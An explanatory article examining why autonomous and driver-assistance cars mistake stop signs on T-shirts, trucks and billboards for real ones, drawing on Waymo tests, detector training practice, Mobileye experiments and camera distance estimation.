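Cars have misread things that trucks carry. In June 2021 a Tesla on a highway displayed an endless trail of traffic lights because it was following a truck loaded with unlit ones, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 533*. The trail would make sense if the software kept treating each light as fixed to the road, and a stop sign on the same truck could fool it in the same way. Cars that read signs have also mistaken speed-limit stickers on trailers for the limit on the road. But neither error shows that a car would brake for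 a stop sign on a truck, or how often that has happened.

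## Why did a printed T-shirt stop a robotaxi?

Road workers and school crossing guards hold up stop signs, so a car has more reason to stop for a sign on a person than for one on a truck. In May 2024 Jason Carr, an electric-bike enthusiast who makes videos in Arizona, showed Waymo robotaxis stopping in front of him while he wore a T-shirt printed with a stop sign. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona*, another machine-written entry in its monitor, dates the case to 5 May and records no harm.

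### Carr's tests

The cars were Waymo's Jaguar I-Pace electric SUVs. In the first trials, Carr came out from behind parked cars and revealed the shirt, and the robotaxi stopped, according to Carscoops. Mulach, a journalist at the Australian site CarExpert, writes that the car drove on once Carr walked away or hid the shirt.

Some commenters objected that the car might have reacted to a man about to step into the road. This was a fair objection, because a careful driver brakes for anyone who appears between parked cars. Carr responded by repeating the test from the sidewalk, and by Mulach's count the cars stopped in three of four further tests. He also tried it after dark, when the cars stopped only some of the time. Neither article gives the number of night trials or makes clear whether they are among the four.

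Three stops in four tries is a small sample, compatible with a true stopping rate anywhere between about 19% and 99%. A bigger problem is that Carr does not appear to have repeated the test in a plain shirt, standing in the same place and pose. If a Waymo stops for a plainly dressed person at that spot 10% of the time, three or more stops in four tries would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, and the print would almost certainly matter. If it stops for such a person 40% of the time, the same result would occur 18% of the time even if the print had no effect. Carr also chose which clips to publish, though he included some in which the trick failed.

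### What the software may have concluded

The stops have at least three possible explanations. The software may have mistaken the printed sign for a real one. It may have classified Carr as a school crossing guard or a flagger, a worker who stops and releases traffic at roadworks. Or the car may have been yielding to a person near the road, regardless of his shirt. Carr suspects that the car mistook him for a construction worker holding a sign, which Carscoops found very reasonable.

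The car in Mulach's account moved off when the sign disappeared, which suggests it may have treated the shirt as a flagger's sign. A flagger's sign, like a school bus's, holds traffic until the flagger turns or lowers it, whereas a car may leave an ordinary stop sign once the way is clear. This isn't decisive, because a car that had stopped for an ordinary stop sign might also have waited for a man standing at the edge of the road.

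Yielding to a pedestrian explains the sidewalk trials poorly, since cars don't normally stop for people standing on sidewalks. It also fits badly with the results at night. Waymo's *Redefine how you move around Phoenix* shows that its cars use lidar, which supplies its own light and should locate a person about as well in the dark as by day. If the cars had been reacting to Carr's body, darkness should have made little difference. A printed shirt, however, probably loses much of its effect after sunset. Carscoops suggested that the fabric reflects less light than a real sign, which sends a car's headlight beam back towards the car. The night results are only weak evidence, though, because the number of night trials is unknown and their locations may not have matched the daytime ones.

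The car may also have stopped because it detected something odd, without ever classifying it as a sign or a flagger. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), published the same month, a car may stop if it judges that to be the safest course, even after a remote assistant has advised it.

A few simple trials would separate the three main explanations:

| Trial | Software reads an ordinary stop sign | Software sees a flagger or guard | Car yields to a person |
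|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shirt, same place and pose | Drives on | Drives on | Stops |
| Shirt stretched over a board at the kerb, nobody nearby | Stops, then goes | Drives on | Drives on |
| Carr stands still on the sidewalk with the shirt in view for a minute | Stops, then goes | Waits until he covers the print | Waits only if he seems about to cross |

The test with the plain shirt is the most urgent of these tests, and ten passes with each shirt would probably be enough to show a large difference. Waymo may not need new trials, because its records from the cars could show how the software classified Carr. The company did not immediately answer Carscoops' request for comment and does not appear to have explained the stops since.

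### Stop paddles and the people who hold them

If the car mistook Carr for a flagger, it would be wrong, but the error would come from a rule it needs. The 2009 edition of FHWA's manual requires adult crossing guards to use an octagonal STOP paddle as their main signalling device. Guards wait for a gap in traffic rather than directing it as police officers do. They then stand in the roadway to show that pedestrians are using the crosswalk or about to, and all vehicles must stop.

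Federal roadwork rules instruct flaggers to stop traffic by facing road users and aiming the paddle at them (Oklahoma DOT's *Chapter 6E. Flagger Control* reproduces an older edition). Carr did roughly the same when he stood at the kerb with his chest towards an approaching car.

Carr lacked other features of a crossing guard. Guards must wear high-visibility reflective clothing, a requirement that Caltrans (2025), California's transport department, kept in a draft of its state manual. They stand in the roadway, while Carr was on the sidewalk for the later trials. They also hold the stop sign on a paddle, while his was printed on his shirt.

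Software could require all of these before stopping the car. The car would then ignore the T-shirt, but it might also ignore a real guard who had not yet stepped off the kerb, or a worker whose vest was hidden behind a parked van. That would be more dangerous than stopping for a T-shirt. Carscoops made a similar point, calling the car's cautious decision "a lot more sensible" if it had taken Carr for a worker.

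Waymo says it prepares its cars for people with signs. Waymo (2023) listed handheld signs among the challenges of construction zones. In a 2024 article on remote assistance, the company included obeying a crossing guard among the common situations its cars can handle. One of its cars got stuck in front of a small parade in Phoenix while a police officer tried to wave it out of the way. Afterward, Waymo said it was using machine-learning models to prepare its cars for officers' hand signals and for "a construction worker holding a stop sign", in a statement quoted in FOX 10 Phoenix's *Driverless Waymo car froze briefly during trip near Downtown Phoenix*.

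These statements make it more likely that the cars took Carr for a flagger. Software trained to respond to a person together with a stop sign would detect nearly the same combination in a man wearing a stop-sign shirt. The statements don't prove it, because none of them is about the T-shirt.

A video from around January 2025 suggests that a robotaxi can give a stop sign priority over the gestures of the person holding it. A construction worker was waving a Waymo through a left turn while pointing a stop sign at it, and the car juddered to a halt and would not turn. Futurism thought a human driver would have easily followed the wave, which is probably true. But the worker's signals contradicted each other, and stopping by mistake is safer than turning by mistake.

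Lidar does not easily solve this problem. Carr was a real person, at the real distance, in a place where a flagger might stand. Lidar measures shape and position, so the colour and lettering of the sign have to come from the cameras. In principle, lidar could show that no flat plate stuck out from Carr's body, but a real paddle held close to a worker's chest would also stick out very little, which is hard to measure, especially from far away. Waymo's cars stopped even though they carry far more equipment than an ordinary car with a windscreen camera.

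A robotaxi has no driver to overrule it, so Carr could apparently keep the car stopped for as long as he kept the shirt in its view, unless the software no longer treated the shirt as a stop sign or a remote assistant stepped in.

### Cars that miss a real crossing guard

Cars have also made the opposite error on the road. In the London tests of three production cars against British road rules, McLachlan and colleagues found that only one, a 2020 BMW 7 Series, could recognise fixed stop and give-way signs, and it identified them correctly. But it failed to identify a stop sign held up by a school crossing guard, and in almost half of the encounters it classified the guard as a small stationary vehicle.

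British drivers must obey a school crossing patrol just as they must obey a police officer, so the sign the BMW missed had legal force. Even with its most advanced assistance switched on, the car did not act on any stop sign, fixed or held. The practical effect was therefore that the driver, who could still see the guard, got no warning.

The paper does not give the number of passes or describe the guard's sign. The sign's design matters because crossing patrols in Britain normally carry a round yellow sign on a pole. A detector trained on red octagons could fail to recognize one without having difficulty with hand-held signs in general. Classifying the guard as a vehicle is harder to excuse, because a car can't recognize that a person is directing traffic if it hasn't detected a person.

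Waymo's record with crossing guards is mixed. In May 2024, the month of Carr's videos, NBC Bay Area surveyed 30 guards at more than 20 San Francisco schools, and nearly a quarter said a Waymo had almost hit them in the past year. One of them, Theresa Dorn, said it had happened to her three times and that the cars "did not recognize me in the intersection". Waymo said it could not explain the incidents without dates and locations.

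A follow-up by NBC Bay Area shows that "close call" meant either that the guard had to rush out of the way or that the car had to brake abruptly, in which case it stopped, but late. The survey reached 30 of the city's more than 170 guards. Some guards considered human drivers worse, and one said of the robotaxis, "They stop better than people," but the survey has no matching figure for human drivers.

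The city nevertheless raised the complaints with Waymo that August. It also added driverless cars to the guards' training for the first time, advising guards to make sure the car has stopped completely before they step out.

The evidence can't show whether Waymo's cars stopped more reliably for a T-shirt than for a crossing guard. Carr ran four planned trials, while the guards were recalling a year of shifts in which most cars presumably stopped without anyone noticing. The guards' accounts do establish that the cars could also fail dangerously, by not stopping for a person with a stop sign.

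Waymo has since had trouble with other temporary controls. In 2026 it recalled 3,871 robotaxis after they had driven into freeway construction zones 13 times in Phoenix and San Francisco, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*. Nobody was hurt. The fault concerned whole work zones, so it is weak evidence about how the cars respond to paddles, but a car that fails to obey a sign could also end up in a work zone.

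### Driver assistance and newer software

The closest thing to a T-shirt test of a driver-assistance system is a video that Tesla owner Fred Hassen posted on 28 April 2020, days after the company began releasing its stop-sign function. A construction worker holds up a stop sign, and the car recognises it and slows to a full stop. Tesla North's *Video Shows Tesla Stopping for Hand-Held Stop Sign at Construction Site* (2020) presented this as evidence of the function's "robust awareness on the road".

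One video can't show whether the car understands roadworks. Software that looked only for red octagons, and ignored who or what was carrying them, would have stopped in the same way, and would presumably stop for Carr's shirt too.

Later Tesla software responds to people as well as signs. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.2.1 recognizes hand gestures and proceeds a red light* (2025) describes a car on Full Self-Driving that moved off from a stop sign when a traffic controller gestured to it, and another that turned left after an oncoming pickup driver waved it through. Tesla Oracle is an enthusiasts' site that collects successes, so these clips show only that the software can respond to gestures. This ability might help a car ignore a stop sign on a T-shirt, because a man standing with his arms at his sides isn't signaling. It might also give pranksters another way to stop or start the car.

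Nobody appears to have published a T-shirt test of a Tesla or any other driver-assistance system, or repeated Carr's trials with Waymo's newer software. Waymo wrote in 2023 that its updates "come out like clockwork", so the version he tested in 2024 has almost certainly been replaced many times.

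## Why does the detector not use the scene around the sign?

A car's camera usually records the billboard, truck or person that shows a stop sign is only a picture. Detectors mostly ignore these surroundings because engineers train them to find signs and name their types, and a sign's face is nearly always enough for both. Pictured stop signs are probably rare in the training images, so learning to tell them from real ones barely improves a network's performance in training.

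### How a detector learns what a stop sign is

Training starts with people drawing boxes around the signs in thousands of photographs. *The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset for Detection and Classification* (Ertler, Mislej and colleagues, 2019) describes how 15 trained annotators did this for 52,453 street images from around the world. They boxed every traffic sign whose shorter side was more than 10 pixels, then chose a matching type from a catalogue of template pictures. The finished set covers 313 types.

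The network proposes boxes, each with a confidence score. The training software compares them with the annotators' boxes and adjusts the network to give higher scores to boxes that match a marked sign and lower scores to the rest.

The overlap of two boxes is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. Ertler and colleagues count a detector's box as correct if its overlap with the sign's box is above 0.5. Suppose a sign fills a box of 40 by 40 pixels, and the network draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 1,200 pixels and cover 2,000, so the overlap is 0.6 and the detection counts as correct. At 15 pixels too far, the overlap falls to 0.45 and the detection counts as wrong.

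This comparison does not depend on what is holding the sign up. If an annotator boxed a stop sign on a billboard, the software rewards the network for finding it, as it would for a sign on a pole.

In early experiments, a single network that both found and classified signs performed poorly, so Ertler and colleagues pass each detected box to a second network. This network receives only a cropped patch of the image, which leaves out most of the pole, billboard or truck. It classifies the patch as one of 313 sign types or "other sign", and separately estimates whether the patch shows a sign at all. The first network could in principle learn from the surroundings, because it receives a wide view of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels at a time during training.

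Researchers have long considered a cropped image of the sign sufficient. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a widely used set of 51,840 images of 43 sign types, leaves a margin of only about 10% around each sign. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues acknowledge in *Man vs. Computer* that real traffic offers rich context, but write that it is "not required for the task of pure classification". In their tests, volunteers named the sign types from the cropped images with high accuracy, and the best neural networks did even better. But the task was only to name the sign, and a person shown a tightly cropped stop sign could not tell whether it was at a junction or on a T-shirt.

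### Why a faithful picture scores as high as a real sign

A network that receives only the crop cannot learn to tell a real stop sign from a picture of one that looks the same within the crop, however much data it has. Suppose a training set contains 10,000 crops of real stop signs and five identical-looking crops of stop signs on posters, which annotators have marked as "not a sign". Cross-entropy, a common training penalty, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. The total penalty is lowest when the network gives every one of these crops, including the posters, a 10,000 in 10,005 chance of being a stop sign, or 99.95%.

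Adding more posters would not help, because it would lower the score equally for posters and real signs. With 10,000 posters, every real stop sign would score 50%, and the car would start to miss them.

A network that receives the whole scene could tell real signs from posters, but training does little to teach it to. If it ignores the surroundings, it receives a penalty of about 7.6 for each of the five posters, or 38 in all. Ten faded real signs that it scored at 2% each would add about the same penalty. Real roads have far more than ten faded signs, so most of the improvement during training will come from recognising those. If the training set contains no posters, ignoring the surroundings adds no penalty.

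Some training methods remove the road scene. *Effortless Deep Training for Traffic Sign Detection* (2019) describes how to train a detector without any photographs of real signs. Software takes the official drawing of each sign, distorts it and blends it into arbitrary natural images. Nobody has to label these images by hand, because the software already knows where it put each sign, and it can produce as many examples of a rare type as of a common one. *Deep Traffic Sign Detection and Recognition Without Target Domain Real Images* (2020) develops the same approach. A detector trained this way learns from stop signs against all sorts of backgrounds, and nothing in its training indicates that some backgrounds make a sign invalid. This helps it find real signs in unfamiliar places, but probably also makes it more likely to accept one on a billboard.

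### The Mobileye experiments

In *bAdvertisement*, Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022) at Ben-Gurion University in Israel tested whether a commercial product takes a sign's surroundings into account. They installed a Mobileye 630 PRO in a Renault Captur. This add-on unit has a camera that sits on the windscreen under the rear-view mirror. It reads road signs, detects hazards, and alerts the driver through a small display.

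The first experiment tested colour. The team projected images of signs onto a white screen on a closed road and drove straight towards it at about 25 km/h. They first checked that the unit detected the signs in their true colours, then repeated the test with colours that no real sign uses. The unit detected the signs in all of those colours too.

Next they projected signs onto the leaves of a tree and drove toward it at the same speed. The unit again reported the signs as real. Nassi and colleagues concluded from these two experiments that the unit classifies a sign by its shape and ignores colour and context.

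The third experiment used a printed lottery advertisement showing a row of winning numbers, which look much like speed-limit signs. The team changed one number from 35 to 30, because the unit recognises a 30 km/h limit but not a 35 km/h one. They fixed the print to the back of a car to imitate a bus advertisement and followed it in the Renault through a closed car park. The unit displayed a 30 km/h limit.

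The team presented this as an attack in which a criminal breaks into a printing house's computer and alters an advertisement before it is printed. But the unit also displayed a limit of 50 km/h, which came from the number 50 in the original, unaltered advertisement. This result is more useful for understanding accidental false positives, because an ordinary lottery poster on a bus could have done the same.

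All three experiments tested the same model of add-on unit, which could only warn the driver and was already dated by 2022. Cars that brake for signs run different software, which may behave differently. The advertisement test involved speed limits, so it is only indirect evidence about stop signs. At 25 km/h, each sign was also in the camera's view for several seconds, far longer than it would be on a main road.

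Nassi and colleagues do not report how many signs they projected or how many times they drove past. Their illustrations include three signs in altered colours. If the team showed only those three, once each, the unit's true rate of accepting such signs could be as low as about 30%.

The tree is also a weak test of context, because real signs often stand in front of trees. The odd features were the leaves showing through the sign's face and the missing pole. The result therefore shows more about the unit's tolerance of a strange texture than about its use of the scene. The hardware may explain the colour result, since a camera that records little colour would lead the unit to accept wrongly coloured signs whatever the software did. The advertisement is the best evidence on context, because a speed limit on the back of a moving car is plainly out of place.

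### Do detectors lack a driver's judgment?

The same researchers have argued more generally that object detectors are feature matchers. On this view, a detector learns the outlines, edges and colours of real objects from its training images, and a good picture has the same features. A driver also considers whether the object is real and makes sense where it is, but a detector does not learn to do this in training. The researchers blame the training data in particular, because it contains real objects but no pictures or projections labelled as fakes.

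The last part of the argument is the strongest, and it agrees with the arithmetic above. In *bAdvertisement*, Nassi and colleagues make the wider claim that leading detectors do not take context into account, but they support it with only a few images, including one of a person on a bus advertisement whom a network marked as a real pedestrian. Such an image shows that the context did not change the network's answer, but the context may still have lowered the score without bringing it below the threshold.

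Other research shows that surroundings contain a lot of information and that networks use some of it. *The contribution of context information*, a study of object recognition in a test car, describes models trained to identify vehicles from facts about the scene, such as the shape of the road area and the position of the ground, with little or no information about the vehicles' appearance. These models were about as accurate as methods that use appearance.

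A sign's surroundings also give clues about which sign belongs there. *CueCAn* (2023) introduced 2,000 video clips of places where a sign is missing but the surroundings still suggest that one belongs there. The clips are meant for training networks to work out which sign is missing, which would be impossible if the scene held no clue. Such clues show where a stop sign is likely, but a car needs a different kind of clue to reject a picture of one. The billboard that stopped Weedman's Tesla stood just before a junction, where a stop sign is very likely.

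Ordinary image classifiers learn to use background cues without being designed to. *Time for a Background Check!* (2020) masked the main object in photographs and tested 32 networks on what was left. The networks that could fit more complicated patterns were better at identifying the hidden object from its background. *Noise or Signal* (2020) found that a standard classifier needed the background to classify 35% of its images correctly.

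*Noise or Signal* also found that better classifiers use the background more but are less affected when it changes. This robustness helps a car recognise a real stop sign in front of a shop window, a mural or a temporary fence. But the more robust a network is, the less an unusual background will lower its confidence in a stop sign on a truck.

Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test with traffic signs, in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*. They rendered artificial images of 82 German sign types in two versions. One version placed each sign in its most likely surroundings, for example a warning about wild animals in the countryside and a warning about children in a town. In the other, the software chose town or countryside at random. They trained three network designs on each version and estimated how much each part of an image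 contributed to the network's answer.

By one of the researchers' two methods, 26% to 38% of the evidence for a network's answer came from outside the sign. Networks trained on signs in matching surroundings usually relied on the background more than networks trained on signs in random surroundings. Some of this outside evidence is the sign's outline, which a network can find only by comparing the sign with whatever is behind it. When the researchers trained networks on signs of a single shape, so that the outline could not help tell the signs apart, the share of evidence from outside the sign fell.

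The background made almost no difference to accuracy. Every network classified more than 99% of the signs correctly, and on any given test set, training with matching instead of random backgrounds changed the accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The sign's face was clearly visible, so the background could hardly improve the accuracy.

Sielemann and colleagues varied the background between town and countryside, but every sign in their images represented a real traffic control, so the background could help a network name a sign's type but not recognize that a sign was only a picture. Their result suggests that networks trained in the usual way learn context weakly and for a different purpose, but it leaves open how much a network could learn if it had to tell a sign on a pole from one on a billboard. "Detectors ignore context" is therefore too strong as a general claim, though it may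 well be true of the unit that Nassi and colleagues tested. Describing the problem as a lack of judgment also makes it sound more permanent than the evidence warrants, since Nassi and colleagues' own remedy was to train extra networks on the missing examples.

### What the training data say about signs that are not controls

Annotators who come across a stop sign on a poster can handle it in several ways, and each teaches the detector something different.

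| What the annotators do | What the detector learns |
|---|---|
| Box it as an ordinary stop sign | A stop sign on a poster is a stop sign |
| Leave it without a box | This patch is background, although thousands of nearly identical patches are stop signs |
| Mark it as an area to ignore | Nothing, because the software neither rewards nor penalises a detection there |
| Box it and mark it as a fake | Whatever the engineers choose, including that it should reject the sign |

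A dataset may also contain no such posters, which seems to be usual. The German benchmark consists only of cropped images of physical road signs. *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Traffic-Sign Detection and Recognition* (2019) describes a Slovenian set of 6,957 images, taken from a company's inventory of the country's signs, that includes only images with at least one traffic sign. This excludes every photograph in which the only sign-like object is an advertisement, and those photographs would have been among the most useful for teaching a detector what to reject.

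Mapillary's set is the main exception. Its annotators could mark an object as a "dummy" if it looked like a sign but wasn't one, and Ertler and colleagues give car stickers and reflections as examples. A stop sign on a billboard or a shirt would presumably qualify. The annotators recorded the attributes that depend on context while they could still see the whole photograph. Ertler and colleagues compare the set with eight other sign datasets and list no attributes of this kind for any of them.

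Engineers could use the label to teach a detector about fakes, but there is no evidence that anyone has done so. Ertler and colleagues write that some of the attributes guided the training of their detector, but their account of the training does not mention dummies. They also do not say how many dummies the annotators found. Their breakdown of all 257,543 boxes adds up exactly without a separate entry for dummies, so any that exist must be counted under another heading, perhaps among the 23,468 signs for which nobody chose a template.

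Broader training data may help. Ertler and colleagues list advertisements, banners and billboards among the objects that software easily confuses with traffic signs. They found that a detector trained on Mapillary's images and then on another dataset mistook fewer billboards for signs than one trained on the other dataset alone, but they judged this from example images and did not count the errors. Learning that a billboard is not a traffic sign is also easier than learning to reject an accurate stop sign printed on one.

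*No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity* (2024) describes a method in which software learns from the answers of many human workers and then labels images itself. One question about each object in the same Mapillary images is whether the camera shows the front or back of a "traffic sign" or of a "regular sign", which apparently means a sign with no traffic function. This is partly meant to filter out false positives before anyone trains a detector on the data. Removing a fake sign from the training images keeps the detector from learning that it is real, but the detector needs to see the sign with the right label to learn to reject it.

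Makers of pedestrian datasets have dealt with the same problem for longer, because people on posters are common in city streets. Annotators for CityPersons, a widely used dataset from 2017, marked statues, mannequins and people on posters as areas to ignore. This is a fairer label for a poster than pedestrian or empty background. But a detector trained on the dataset is not penalized for reporting a poster as a person, so training does not correct this mistake.

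Larger traffic sign datasets have not yet added more of the missing examples. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) combined published datasets and other public images into more than 1.2 million samples. They cropped the images to the signs, partly to reduce "background interference", and sorted them into 454 categories. All but one of these belong to four groups of working signs: restriction, prohibition, warning and guidance. The last is a catch-all called "other", and there is no category for pictures of signs.

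Zhao and colleagues described each category's rules and the scenes that go with it, and they use these descriptions to test models that combine images with language. Here too, the scene helps to name the sign, so a model could get every category right and still accept all the stop signs on billboards as real.

The most recent systems leave the detector unchanged and judge context in separate steps afterwards. In Qualcomm's research system, Lazar and colleagues check whether a sign sits inside a larger one, such as a speed limit printed on an information board. The check compares the positions and angles of the boxes the detector draws around the two signs, and it is right about 99% of the time. But it needs both boxes, and the detector may never draw one around a billboard, because a billboard is not a traffic sign.

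Their check of whether a sign is relevant to the car's lane is much less accurate. A rule based on the distance to the nearest lane found 89% of the relevant signs, but only 54% of the signs it marked as relevant were. A second rule about the sign's position raised the 54% to 64% without losing any relevant signs. The remaining errors were ordinary mistakes about which road or lane a sign belongs to, and nobody had tried to fool the system with a picture.

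## Why can a large picture pass for a nearby sign?

A car that relies on a single camera can badly misjudge how far away a stop sign is, and can mistake a large, distant picture of one for an ordinary sign nearby.

### One image fits many distances

A simple formula gives the size of an object in a camera image:

width in pixels = focal length in pixels × real width ÷ distance

The focal length is fixed by the lens and sensor, and a longer one makes everything in the image larger. Doubling both an object's real width and its distance leaves its width in pixels unchanged, so its image alone can't reveal either. Reddy and Liu write in *Typography-Based Monocular Distance Estimation for Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2026) that finding the distance from one image takes "an extra assumption that supplies a real-world length".

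In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a standard 30-inch (0.762 m) stop sign 50 m away is about 15 pixels wide (1,000 × 0.762 ÷ 50). A 3.05 m wide picture of a stop sign on a billboard 200 m away appears the same width, as does a 0.38 m print on a shirt 25 m away. Software that assumed every stop sign was 0.762 m wide would place all three 50 m ahead.

Ordinary traffic produces the same ambiguity. *MonoPRIO* (Davies, Meng and colleagues, 2026) shows two cars from a widely used set of driving images that take up almost the same area in the image, although one is 3.45 m long and 16.4 m away and the other is 4.82 m long and 25.1 m away. The detector it builds on calculates distance from its own estimate of an object's real height, so an error in that estimate also makes the distance wrong.

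Reddy and Liu measure distance using the characters on US license plates, because regulations keep their height between 63 and 72 mm. Even so, assuming the national average height can make the distance wrong by about 12%. Stop signs vary much more in size. The smallest sign allowed on a school bus arm is 0.45 m across, and some roadside signs measure 48 inches (1.22 m). An octagon 15 pixels wide could therefore be a bus sign about 30 m away or a large roadside sign about 80 m away, both legally binding.

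### Where the post meets the road

The software can use the point where an object meets the ground to estimate its distance, because the camera's height above the road is known. If the road is flat and the camera is 1.4 m up, the foot of a signpost 50 m away appears 28 pixels below the horizon. The foot of a billboard 200 m away appears 7 pixels below it, and the shoes of a person 25 m away appear 56 pixels below it.

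Some networks learn to use this clue. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* (2019), van Dijk and de Croon pasted cars into street photographs and varied their size, their position on the road, or both. When only the size changed, the network they tested, MonoDepth, estimated the same distance. This is one older network, tested mainly on cars, but it shows that a single-camera system need not judge distance by size. However, according to *You Only Look Bottom-Up for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2024), most single-camera 3D detectors infer an object's position mainly from its size in the image, and would do better if they also used the point where it touches the ground.

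The clue fails when a hedge hides the foot of the billboard or the road is not flat. Camera tilt also affects it, since a tilt of one degree moves everything in the image by about 17 pixels, which could make a post 50 m away seem about 130 m away. MonoDepth corrected for only 60% to 70% of such changes. The driver who filmed the Burger King sign was coming over a hill, where a calculation that assumes a flat road would be least reliable.

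### What changes as the car moves

A moving car captures many images of the same sign, and objects at different distances grow at different rates in those images. The table shows the earlier examples after the car has driven 10 m, along with a full-size sign on a truck that keeps pace with the car.

| Object | Real width | Distance at the start | Width at the start | Width after 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
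| Roadside stop sign | 0.762 m | 50 m | 15 pixels | 19 pixels |
| Picture on a billboard | 3.05 m | 200 m | 15 pixels | 16 pixels |
| Print on a shirt, wearer standing still | 0.38 m | 25 m | 15 pixels | 25 pixels |
| Sign on a truck keeping pace | 0.762 m | 50 m | 15 pixels | 15 pixels |

The software can calculate the starting distance without assuming a real width. It multiplies the distance driven by the new width in pixels, then divides by the growth in pixels. For the roadside sign, that is 10 × 19.05 ÷ 3.81, or 50 m. The software can then work out that the picture on the billboard is 3 m wide, far too large for a roadside sign.

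The rate at which an object grows in the image also gives the time until the car reaches it. In *Forward collision warning with a single camera*, Dagan, Mano and colleagues calculate the time to a collision directly from the size and position of vehicles in the image. At 35 mph a car covers 10 m in about 0.64 seconds. If a sign becomes a quarter wider in the image in that time, the car will reach it about 2.6 seconds later, whatever the sign's size.

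The differences are small at long range, and every measurement has some error. Reddy and Liu put the smallest error in measuring a character's height at about half a pixel. If the second measurement in the example were off by that much, the calculated distance would be between 45 and 56 m for the roadside sign and between about 130 and 510 m for the billboard, so the software could still tell them apart. But if the real sign is 100 m away and a billboard of the same apparent size is 400 m away, both start at 7.6 pixels and measure 8.5 and 7.8 after the car travels 10 m. Half a pixel of error in each measurement could hide that difference, and vibration, blur or a branch across one edge would make the errors larger.

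A car can tell the two apart more easily if it waits, because after 50 m of driving the real sign would be 15 pixels wide and the picture on the billboard still under 9. However, a car that waits has less road left to stop in if the sign is real.

Measuring how the image grows as the car approaches can't distinguish a real sign from a picture of the right size, such as a stop sign 0.762 m wide on a poster at the kerb. It would give the shirt print's true width of 0.38 m, but that is only slightly smaller than a school bus sign, so a size limit strict enough to reject the shirt would come close to rejecting some portable stop signs.

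Signs on trucks are easier to reject while the truck is moving. *Detecting and recognizing traffic signs*, a Mobileye patent by Stein, Shachar and colleagues (2011), describes trucks that carry speed-limit signs on the back. Their system discards a sign whose movement in the image does not match that of a fixed object. For parked trucks, they propose using the car's lane detection to check whether the sign is in a parking lane.

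A patent doesn't show what a product does. The Mobileye unit in the lottery-advertisement experiment accepted a speed limit on the back of a moving car, so either it lacked this check or the check failed.

### Teslas that stopped too early

In August 2022 a Tesla owner who posts as Cowcumber noticed that the car, which was running a test version of Full Self-Driving, slowed far too early for the stop signs at certain freeway exits. *Teslas Can Be Tricked Into Stopping Too Early by Bigger Stop Signs* (Stumpf, 2022) reports that the owner measured a sign at one exit at just over 48 inches tall, while those in the owner's neighbourhood were 30 inches. Autoblog (2022) reported that the owner had to cancel the system to avoid being hit from behind.

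Cowcumber asked whether the car interpreted "60 percent larger" as "60 percent closer". The formula gives a smaller error, because software that assumed a 30-inch sign would place a 48-inch one at 30/48 of its true distance, or 37.5% closer. A car meant to stop 5 m before the sign would then stop 8 m before it.

Another owner, Omar Qazi, had reached the same conclusion about Marina Boulevard, which he said had "giant stop signs". In his video, the car's display showed a stop sign between two parked cars, several feet before the intersection, although the real sign stood close to the crosswalk. Qazi said the problem had become less frequent with updates. Carscoops quotes another owner whose car braked hard near his house and displayed several misplaced stop signs, but his post does not mention the signs' size.

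Other people disputed the explanation, arguing that Tesla's software used "time-based positioning" and that a sign's size had no effect on where the car stopped. Stumpf does not explain the term, but it may mean locating a sign from how its image changes as the car moves, which requires no assumption about size. Tesla does not appear to have confirmed either account. Stumpf could not ask because the company had closed its press department.

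The owners' account is plausible but unproven. Freeway exits differ from neighbourhood streets in more than sign size. For example, cars arrive faster, and the stop line may be in a different place relative to the sign. Marina Boulevard is not a freeway exit, which makes size a more likely cause, but nobody seems to have measured the signs there. Putting a 30-inch sign and then a 48-inch one on the same post would have tested whether size was the cause.

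If the car estimated a sign's distance from its apparent size, a billboard picture four times the normal width would seem to be at a quarter of its true distance, and the car would start braking much too soon. That would fit the behavior of Weedman's Tesla, which stopped in the middle of the road.

### What lidar, radar and maps add

Lidar measures distance directly, so it removes the ambiguity wherever its pulses hit the sign. Combined with the camera image, it would show that the octagon on the billboard is 3 m wide. Lidar is less useful at long range. Lazar and colleagues found that only a handful of laser points land on a sign more than 100 m away.

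Radar also measures distance, and it can distinguish a moving truck from a fixed object by how fast the gap is closing. But it measures sideways position poorly, according to Reddy and Liu, so it may not show which lane an object is in. It also can't detect what is printed on a surface.

A depth sensor could expose a stop sign projected onto the road, because no upright object stands there. But billboards, trucks and people are solid, so the sensor detects an object where the picture appears to be. If the picture is also the size of a real sign, the distance measurement makes the false positive look more credible.

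Lidar can still help by showing the shape around the sign, such as a thin post or a wide panel. But the software has to learn how to use this context, just as it would with a camera image.

A car can use a map to find where to stop, regardless of how large the sign is. If the freeway exits in Cowcumber's case had been mapped accurately, the software could have used the mapped position instead of its estimate from the image. Stein and colleagues suggest checking a recognised sign against GPS or an electronic map. But a map can't include the sign on a bus that has just pulled up, or a paddle that a road worker has just raised.

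### Why real signs shine

Real signs, unlike most pictures, have a retroreflective surface, which sends light back towards its source instead of scattering it in all directions. *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* (Zhang, Owor and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the US minimum values. The white parts of a stop sign must return at least 35 candelas per lux per square metre and the red parts at least 7, and the white must return at least three times as much as the red.

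Lidar can measure how strongly a sign reflects light by day as well as at night. *Autonomous Shuttles for Last-Mile Connectivity* (2019) reports that a street sign generally reflects much more laser light back to the sensor than its surroundings do. Ordinary ink on paper or cotton scatters light, which may be why Carr's T-shirt stopped fewer cars after dark. If the camera shows a stop sign but the lidar records only a weak reflection from the same spot, the sign is probably a print.

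A camera can use a sign's reflectivity only at night, and less reliably than lidar can. Stein and colleagues describe looking for bright spots in the dark, since headlights can make a sign bright enough to saturate the image sensor. But a billboard lit by its own lamps is bright too, so a camera could mistake it for a reflective sign. Lidar avoids this mistake because it measures the reflection of its own pulses.

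A strong reflection doesn't prove that a sign is in force, because a real sign carried as cargo is just as reflective, and so is a picture printed on reflective film.

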